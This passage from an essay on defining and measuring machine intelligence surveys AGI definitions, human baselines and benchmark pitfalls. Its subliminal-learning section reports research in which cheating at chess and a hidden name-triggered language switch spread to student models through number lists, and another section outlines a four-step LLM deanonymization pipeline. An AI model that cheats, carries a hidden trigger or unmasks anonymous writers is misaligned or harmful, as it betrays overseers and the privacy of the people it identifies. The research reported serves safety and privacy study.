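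These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to rule them out. One could require the reference machine to closely resemble some ordinary computer, but then somebody has to choose that computer. The proof shows that universal intelligence still needs a reference point, which is a chosen machine rather than a chosen group of people. It doesn't show that a sensible choice of machine would give silly rankings.

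The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A hospital manager could object to this preference on practical grounds, because a hospital would take an enormous program to describe. It would therefore have almost no weight in Υ, and a machine's score would be a very poor guide to how well the machine would work there.

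### Why Chollet keeps people as the reference point

Chollet (2019), whose paper introduced the ARC puzzles, cares less about how well a system performs than about how efficiently it learns. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

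Priors are what a system knows before it starts a task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is higher when a task differs more from anything the system has prepared for. Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of built-in knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. By this formula, the quick learner is 50 times as intelligent, because its priors and experience total 20 units and the other program's total 1,000.

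The formula gives Deep Blue little credit for beating Kasparov, because programmers supplied most of what it needed. Hernández-Orallo (2016) similarly suggests in *AI Evaluation* that it was actually Deep Blue's research team that defeated Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer.

Chollet agrees that people aren't universally intelligent. They find their way easily in two dimensions and with some effort in three, but are practically helpless in four. Yet he considers a human reference point "necessary", because efficiency always depends on the range of tasks, and tasks that matter to people are the only range that researchers can currently set and judge meaningfully. A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge, so he designed the ARC puzzles to assume only priors as close as possible to those that people are born with. ARC Prize, the organization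 behind the benchmark, still defines AGI as a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans".

This practical defense of the human comparison holds even though people are specialized. Its drawback is that a system that learned quickly in four dimensions but slowly in two would get no credit for its four-dimensional ability, which people lack.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to it. Legg and Hutter had argued in 2007 that the definition of intelligence shouldn't include how efficiently an agent uses computing resources. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Their measure does give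 higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss out on reward while they are learning.

The difference matters for language models, which are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Legg and Hutter's measure is based only on what a model can do from now on, while Chollet's lowers a model's score for the amount of text it was trained on.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

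Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to abandon AGI as a goal. Their co-authors are Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. They defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
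3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. Researchers should aim instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence. They think the most promising route is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, combined with world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions.

Definitions of AGI differ along two axes. The first is whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count, which could be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The well-educated-adult definition requires a machine to do what humans can do. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", limits the scope to important tasks that humans can do. Chollet's definition is about the ability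 to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues then ask whether each definition is feasible, consistent with its own claim to generality, and possible to assess. Of the seven entries in their table of verdicts, four fail on consistency, two on feasibility and one on assessment. The well-educated-adult definition is among the inconsistent ones, because human cognition isn't general, and they also call it "unnecessarily narrow". The table has a slip that shows how much judgment is involved. OpenAI's wording appears twice, once under another paper's name, and is inconsistent in one row and impossible to assess in the other. (They do say that some definitions have several faults and that the table gives only one for each.)

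Their main example of human limits is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. He is superb by human standards but not compared with the best computers, and writing a program that would beat him is no longer especially hard. They argue that people in general are bad at chess, and that we fail to notice because we compare Carlsen only with other people. Like Moravec, they give an evolutionary explanation, which is that chess never mattered to survival. They add that some animals find their way by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level.

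The example shows that a human reference point can make a mediocre performance look outstanding. It is weaker evidence about generality, which is separate from level of ability. Carlsen plays a game that humans did not evolve to play, and he can also drive a car and hold a conversation. Legg and Hutter used chess champions to make nearly the opposite point. They wrote that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

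The charge of inconsistency is mostly about a word. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had written "human-level intelligence" instead of "general intelligence", their test would be the same and the contradiction would be gone. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because people who believe that humans are general will try to build imitations of humans. That is an argument that the goal is too narrow, and it is the better of their two objections. As the ten-ability test showed, a score based on a well-educated adult can't measure abilities that no adult has. But this objection applies to the definition only as a goal or a measure of power. A researcher who wants to know when machines can do everything an educated person can do needs a narrow definition.

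They also cite Legg and Hutter in support, quoting them as saying that human intelligence is "far too limited". In the 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter use those words to describe a human-centered view of machine intelligence, not human intelligence itself.

### Are brains general in Turing's sense?

LeCun had been making the argument in public before the paper came out. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk hold that the human brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time and memory. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory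 and data.

If he is right, the definition Hassabis himself uses, a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can, is no longer self-contradictory.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

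The arguments on both sides have gaps. The ability to carry out any computation is common. Even a cheap programmable calculator would have it with unlimited memory, and nobody thinks calculators are generally intelligent. Hassabis needs the claim about *learning*, which doesn't follow from the ability to compute. A person with pencil, paper and great patience could execute any program line by line, but might not be able to discover it from examples.

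The reply that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems applies to any intelligence. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no answer to every possible combination of 300 yes-or-no facts. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most such rules can't be described more briefly than by listing every answer, and no brain or computer could store that list. Even a superhuman adaptable intelligence would therefore cover an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems, so this measure can't be used to judge whether people are more or less general than machines.

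People can learn a far wider range of things than other animals or Deep Blue can, and Hassabis is right to call that general in an ordinary sense. His claim is comparative, so it is compatible with that of LeCun and his co-authors, who are right that there may be important tasks outside the human range.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue mathematically that true generality is impossible. They base this on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, and take it to mean that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They conclude that a definition covering anything computable isn't feasible.

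A small case shows how the theorem works. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Suppose a program sees the first two and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for four of the eight sequences: 000, 011, 100 and 111. The rule "choose the opposite" is right for the other four. Every other rule is also right for four, so no rule beats any other over all eight sequences.

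The result depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If half the sequences come from a source that produces only 000 or 111, and the rest are random, then repeating the last digit is right 75% of the time and choosing the opposite is right 25% of the time. Repeating does better because the world in this example has some structure, and the method fits it.

Structure becomes very rare in longer sequences. Of all the strings of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in a thousand have a description at least 11 digits shorter than the string. An average that weights all possible problems equally is therefore mostly an average over noise, where no learner can do better than chance.

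Hernández-Orallo says that people usually misunderstand these theorems, and that their conditions are implausible for real-world problems. The theorems require that shuffling the problems leave their probabilities unchanged, as would be the case if the problems were strings of random bits. Physical laws and living things produce problems with patterns, so some methods can be better on average than others. He adds that for optimization, the search for the best solution among many, the advantage seems very small. Chollet, who shares the view that human intelligence is limited, also points out that the theorems assume a uniform average that doesn't describe our universe.

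Legg and Hutter had answered the objection in 2007. Universal intelligence doesn't weight environments equally, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it. They allowed that someone might one day prove a broader theorem that limits every computable agent, but they knew of none. An agent also doesn't have to perform well in every environment to count as intelligent under their definition, because their measure, Υ, is a scale with no passing score. The weights in Υ add up to no more than 1, so for any positive amount of weight, however small, there is a finite set of environments such that all the others together weigh less than that amount.

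Goldfeder and colleagues offer a second version of the argument, based on resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist with the same energy should outperform it. This argument is distinct from the No Free Lunch theorem. It assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, which is often false. For example, a child who learns to add columns of digits can solve an unlimited number of sums with a single method.

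The paper also makes a weaker claim, that a learner can do well only if its assumptions fit its problems. The objections above don't refute this claim, and it is correct, but it doesn't determine how narrow the assumptions need to be. The assumption that simple patterns tend to continue, for example, helps with a huge range of problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, is good evidence that a narrow system can be very useful, but not that a broader system must do worse. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They also acknowledge that some large models send different inputs to different specialized parts. Users of such a model still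 have a single system that can do many things. Experiments are needed to find out how much performance a system loses by being general.

### Does the alternative avoid people?

Goldfeder and colleagues define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They disagree with Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence. They also oppose using a checklist of skills, since the number of possible skills is unlimited.

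Their definition is better than the well-educated-adult one because it counts abilities outside the human range and doesn't require a system to have mastered every human skill at once. But its first half still uses humans as the reference point, at a higher level. To judge whether a system exceeds humans at any task they can do, an examiner needs to know how well humans do it, and has to decide whether to compare the system with Carlsen or with an average adult.

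The definition also has trouble meeting the paper's own requirement that a goal be assessable. OpenAI's definition fails this requirement because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks, and superhuman adaptable intelligence covers a larger set. Measuring learning speed instead of skill doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator can still only try a sample of tasks, and a system that learns languages quickly might learn to handle tools slowly. The paper also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as possibilities.

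### Savants and strange intelligence

Much of the discussion of AI's future assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AGI in the middle, and superintelligence at the top. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress, so someone who predicts an exponential "intelligence explosion" also assumes the model, because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows.

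Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single quantity of general intelligence. To calculate one, a researcher would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one model and a very different score under an equally reasonable one. They also consider the human standard unprincipled, and ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, aren't the standard. A person in the deep sea or the middle of the sky would fail at almost all of their plans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to think of intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals. In their view, it is more general when the range of goals and environments is broader, and there is no correct way to reduce it to one number.

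The argument is convincing against exact scores, but some systems can still be ranked. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however a researcher weights the tasks. Bostrom's superintelligence, which beats the best humans in practically every field, ranks at the top for this reason, without a single scale. Ranking is harder in the middle, where "human-level" is supposed to be, because one system is better at some things and worse at others. Even there, a single score would lose little information if machines that are good at one thing tended to be good at the rest, and whether they do is a statistical question.

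Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant" for systems with very uneven abilities. Schneider includes chatbots, which are much broader than a chess program but have weaknesses that most adults don't. Under a strict definition, an AGI must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, and Schneider argues that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" as well as improved to qualify. The same was true of Turing's imitation game. Schneider warns that people who expect machines to act just like us before they become superintelligent might be caught off guard.

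Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the history of the idea of a "savant" carefully because many autistic people find it deeply problematic. They also distinguish familiar from strange intelligence. The more an intelligence resembles ours, the more familiar it is. It can be familiar outwardly, if it acts as we do, or inwardly, if it uses similar mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. The terms are openly centered on people, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard as more honest than presenting human strengths as an objective scale.

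Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of strangeness is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a program misclassify it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People have comparable weaknesses, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. This is fair for isolated results, but failures at many unrelated tasks would count against a system's generality on their definition too.

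The table below uses invented scores to show what happens when an uneven system catches up with people. A score of 100 is a typical adult's level in each ability.

| Ability | Today | After repairs to the weak abilities only | After a gain of 70 points in every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 250 | 250 | 320 |
| Factual knowledge | 180 | 180 | 250 |
| Planning over several weeks | 60 | 100 | 130 |
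| Forming new memories | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average** | **130** | **158** | **200** |

The system's average ability is already above human level today, although it can barely form memories. Its weakest ability reaches human level only in the last two columns, and by then the system is far above people in mathematics and knowledge, even if those abilities haven't improved since today. *A Definition of AGI* uses the weakest-ability standard, since a system has to earn full marks for all ten abilities. Unless all its abilities reach human level at the same time, the first system to meet that standard will be well beyond a well-educated adult in some of them.

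This reasoning assumes that developers can repair a weakness without damaging a strength. If the two abilities competed for the same capacity, mathematics might fall from 250 to 150 while memory rose to 100, and the finished system would be closer to a person. But it would have a human profile only if it lost all its advantages, and few developers would have a reason to let that happen.

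## Controlled comparisons of people and machines

Psychologists distinguish performance from competence because one does not always reflect the other. A student can pass an exam by cheating, for example, or know the subject well and fail because of nerves. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

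The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and it helps explain sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped." This is grammatical (the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped), but most English speakers get lost in it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) attributes this to limited working memory rather than ignorance of grammar. A gap in people's grammar wouldn't explain why the difficulty grows with each extra clause and varies with details such as whether the innermost clause contains a pronoun.

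Examiners know from long experience what makes capable people fail, so they provide quiet rooms and practice questions. They know much less about what makes a capable machine fail, or how an incapable one might pass.

### Failing at something the machine can do

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating machines by judging them as people. The first, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is treating every failure as proof that the competence is missing, without checking whether some other factor caused it. The same problem arises in animal research, where an animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may recognize itself but not care about the mark.

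A 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested language models' grammar in two ways. In the first, the model was given "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was better English. In the second, Hu and Frank asked no question and measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The two methods gave different results across model sizes and datasets, and the models often did better on the second, which tested their use of grammar without requiring the separate skill of answering questions about it.

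Unequal preparation can distort comparisons between people and machines. In a 2022 experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

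A 2026 result cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) supports this point. It comes from a false-belief test, which checks whether the test taker can work out that somebody believes something untrue. A model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show this ability in the probabilities it gave to different endings.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, provide clearer numbers. They showed models comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked for the username of whoever wrote each one. Separately, they had each model rate how familiar it was with each account. Then they varied how much the model could think before answering. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

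| The model's familiarity with the account | Correct at low effort | Correct at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

Given time, the model could often recognize writers it knew slightly, but someone who tested it only at low effort would conclude that it hardly ever could. The 38% is a rough figure because that row covers only 19 accounts. Extra thinking helped much less with unfamiliar accounts, where the model probably had little or nothing to recall.

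It is harder to decide which demands count as side factors. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues attributed the failures to counting rather than analogy, because the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools.

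Some models still count badly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, how often a given letter occurred in a list of about a dozen words. The model was right 27% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, since the answer was always between 0 and 10. This makes Webb's explanation plausible, but doesn't show that poor counting caused the failures on the puzzles.

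A defender of AI could also excuse any failure by calling some part of the task a side factor. The excuse is credible only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. If counting is the problem, a model with a reliable counting tool should solve the scrambled puzzles. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell are probably right.

### Succeeding by an unfamiliar method

The second error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to accept that a machine matches people at a task but treat any difference in method as evidence that the machine lacks real competence.

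A neural network can learn to do simple arithmetic by a method few people would use. In modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, a person might work out the time five hours after nine o'clock by adding 9 and 5 and subtracting 12 to get 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a small neural network that had learned modular addition and found that it used trigonometry to add numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, its method would amount to turning 9 into an angle of 270 degrees and 5 into 150 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The method is general and works for numbers the network never saw together in training.

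The same network also illustrates the first error. It memorized many answers early in training. After the general method formed, these answers interfered with it, and the network kept doing badly on new sums until later training removed them. A test during that period would have missed an ability the network already had.

Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. A program that stored the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would get a perfect score on any test within that range but fail on 100 + 1. Unlike this program, Nanda's network has learned to add, although it doesn't add the way people do either.

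Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked participants to rate the logic of two essays on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, without telling them which was which. About nine in ten participants guessed correctly. People who rated the AI essay lower also tended to say that AI is weak at reasoning, while those who rated it higher tended to credit AI with clear logic. Some who rated it lower said that it lacked evidence, and some who rated it higher praised the studies it cited, which the AI had made up.

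This only weakly supports the charge of chauvinism. The study used a single pair of essays, participants gave their views of AI in the same session, and a low rating may have caused a low opinion of AI as easily as the reverse. Participants also judged a finished essay rather than the method behind it.

Someone who defends measuring machines against people could answer, as *A Definition of AGI* does, that people are the only available example of general intelligence. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with people, but say that human abilities should guide the search rather than set conditions a machine must meet. If an ability is defined partly by how brains carry it out, no computer can have it, whatever experiments show.

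### Passing without the ability

It is just as easy to credit a machine with an ability it lacks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, researchers found that BERT relied partly on a shortcut: it treated the second sentence as following from the first whenever the first contained all its words. By this shortcut, "The judge resigned" follows from "The lawyer who advised the judge resigned", even though it was the lawyer who resigned. A person who did well on the original test would be unlikely to make that mistake.

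Another problem is that language models may have already seen famous psychological tests during training. In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally's belief is out of date. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that language models have probably read this test and its answer. The test also covers only a small part of understanding other minds, for which a 2020 review found 220 different tasks and measures. Psychologists designed it to detect a milestone in child development, so passing it is a poor guide to how a model would handle a real quarrel between two colleagues.

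*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes that when a machine does well on a test of some mental ability, researchers should try to get the same result from a system that nobody would credit with a mind. If they succeed, the score alone can't establish that the machine has the ability. This is a sensible check on claims about how people think, the paper's main concern. Claims about what a machine can do need a further step, because two systems with equal scores on one test may do very differently on another.

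A more direct check is to change a suspicious clue and leave everything else the same. Desai and colleagues did this in another experiment, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a document. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it mentioned a date before language models were common. This was a bad argument when an AI had written up a person's ideas. For such documents, the model correctly identified who wrote the prose 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it used the date.

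To find out how much the dates mattered, the researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Opus 5.5 and two other leading models each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas. That was no more than they changed when the same test was run twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, so it relied on the dates as a shortcut much more than the others did. Reaching this conclusion did not require deciding whether the models read as people do.

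### The case for better human comparisons

Ying and colleagues want researchers to keep comparing machines with people, but to do it properly, at least when the claim is that a machine is human-like. By "human-like" they mean that the machine's behavior resembles ours, including its mistakes, its uncertainty and the range of answers it gives, whatever happens inside it.

The study used 30 questions from each of nine existing benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humor, moral judgment and reading other people's intentions. Each benchmark has a single official answer to every question. The 117 participants, recruited online, gave 2,685 responses. Instead of choosing an answer, they set a slider between 0 and 100 and then rated their confidence.

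On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, but 45% on whether a remark was supportive, where random guessing would give 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model with a perfect score on all nine benchmarks would therefore have disagreed with these participants about three times in ten.

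Many answers fell in the middle of the scale even when people were confident. Someone can be quite sure that a remark is mildly supportive, but a yes-or-no label can't record that. The study collected only about ten responses per question, all through one recruitment website. That is enough to cast doubt on the official answers, but it is limited evidence of how opinions vary across a population, which Ying and colleagues want future benchmarks to show.

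They also want benchmarks to be based on a theory of the ability being tested and to use richer, more realistic tasks. Keeping the disagreement among people's labels can also have practical benefits. In a 2019 study they cite, image classifiers that learned from the full spread of labels instead of the majority's choice performed better on new kinds of images and were harder to fool with altered ones.

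Ying and colleagues' main practical reason for wanting human-like AI is that people can predict it. We work with others partly by imagining what they will do next, which is easier when a partner reasons and makes mistakes in familiar ways. Human-like systems could also stand in for people in pilot studies and product tests, and help scientists understand the human mind. Questions about humor or manners may have no standard of correctness apart from what people think.

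These are good reasons to want human-like AI for some uses, but they don't make resemblance to humans a measure of intelligence. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that copying human errors could be counterproductive in proving theorems or predicting protein structures. They leave open which applications would benefit most and which human biases a machine should share. Their position is compatible with that of Millière and Rathkopf, who object to requiring a human method when the question is whether a machine can do the task at all.

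### Naming the author of an anonymous text

Even an excellent human benchmark will miss an ability that nobody thought to test in people. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026) described one that the journalist Kelsey Piper found with her private tests of new models, in which she pastes in unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her, even in writing from high school and in genres in which she had never published. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that 150 words were enough, and that its own writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the model may have read the book. Other models did worse, and Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

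Desai and colleagues later tested this on a large scale, using 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had been a program chair of the conference and knew who had written each review. Nobody had published the reviews, with or without the reviewers' names, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Without web access or a list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%, while a random guess from the list would almost never be right.

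Some of the clues are ordinary, such as reviewers citing their own work. In a separate set of published reviews, the model named 80% of the reviewers who did this and 17% of those who didn't. But subject matter explains only part of the model's success. In a test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of the papers when given a few keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

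These comparisons are between models, so there is no human score to compare with the 55%. People have some of this ability, since an editor may recognize a regular contributor's style at once, but an editor knows perhaps a few hundred writers well. The model's advantage seems to come largely from how many people's writing it has learned from, and it does almost as badly with unfamiliar writers as anyone would.

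Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied a related task that uses many texts by the same person. They started from 987 profiles on the professional network LinkedIn and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on the technology forum Hacker News. They already knew the answers, because these people had linked their accounts publicly, and they removed the links and names before the test. The method has four steps:

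1. A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program finds the 100 accounts most similar to the profile.
3. Language models compare those candidates and choose one, or none.
4. A confidence score determines whether to report the match.

With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older technique, which relied on fixed categories such as employer and city, found 0.1%. The 45.1% may be too high for people who want to hide, because they are probably harder to find than people who link their accounts in public.

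Lermen and colleagues estimate that a skilled investigator would need hours for work that their AI agents did in minutes, though they didn't time any investigators. In another experiment, the agents cost between $1 and $4 per person. The researchers think AI's advantage in this task is mainly its low cost, because it uses the same clues that an investigator would. If so, the machine might score no higher than a good detective on a test with one anonymous account and no time limit, and the score wouldn't reflect its ability to search for thousands of people in a day.

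### Passing on traits through unrelated data

A stranger case comes from safety research on fine-tuning, which is extra training given to a finished model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers. A "student" model trained on the rest is more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

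Dubiński and colleagues found that much more than a preference for certain animals can spread this way. In one experiment, they pushed the teacher into cheating at computer chess. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before the training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this push did so in at most 7.3%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. The weak letter counting described earlier also improved, from 27% to 60%, after a student trained on a good counter's answers to unrelated questions.

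There is no obvious human baseline for subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) says that the statistical traces are hard for people to discern, and one could measure that by showing people the numbers and asking which animal the teacher model preferred. But this would test whether people notice a pattern, and the student model changes without having to notice one. It is also doubtful that "ability" is the right word, since neither model is trying to do anything. A list of skills like the one behind the AGI Score would probably not include subliminal learning, which researchers found by studying how models change in training.

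The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues raised one model's preference for wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test used the same background instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13%. The effect also disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students, so their results extend the range of traits that can spread but don't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA.

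Transfer also works far better between closely related models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats produced a million lists of numbers. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on these lists named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, compared with only a few percent for a student built on Meta's Llama.

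## Statistical studies of how machine abilities are structured and scaled

A vocabulary test covers a few dozen words, but teachers use the result to judge how many thousands of words a child knows and how well the child will cope with a new textbook. They can do this because psychologists have tested many people and worked out which scores correlate. The ten abilities in the AGI Score come from that research. Researchers have to compare the scores of many machines to find out whether abilities divide up the same way in machines.

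### How factor analysis works

Suppose several hundred people take four tests. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that the scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that one score is no help in guessing the other. These are the (invented) results:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.42 |

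Researchers use factor analysis to describe the correlations between tests with fewer numbers. Here four are enough: 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. Multiplying any two of them gives the correlation between those tests, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists call each number a loading, which is the test's correlation with a factor that nobody has measured directly. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The squares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, so the factor explains 57.5% of the variance on average. Real correlations never fit this neatly, and researchers add a second factor if the first leaves too much unexplained.

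A factor summarizes correlations without explaining them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer distinguishes the statistical *g*, which researchers find in nearly every set of mental tests, from the theory that *g* is a real capacity in the mind. In one rival theory, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on many small, unrelated skills. If the mind had 100 such skills and each test drew on 60 of them at random, any two tests would share about 36, so their scores would correlate at about 0.6. A strong general factor would appear even though there was no general ability.

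### Would the test measure the same thing in a machine?

Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same level of an ability have the same chance of each score in both groups. An arithmetic test with wordy English problems could fail this check because it mostly measures arithmetic among native speakers but partly measures English among recent immigrants. A lower average among the immigrants wouldn't show that they were weaker at arithmetic.

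Researchers first check whether the same factors appear in both groups, then whether each test has the same loadings in both, and finally whether people from different groups with equal ability get equal scores on average. They can compare the groups' averages only if all three hold. Comparing people with machines this way would require large samples of both people and models to answer the same questions.

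Without that check, there is little reason to assume that a human test works on a machine. Ernest Davis pointed out that exam designers assumed a human test taker, and Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make the same point about psychological tests in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

### The search for a general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates from the 3,862 entries, which left 591 models. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge.

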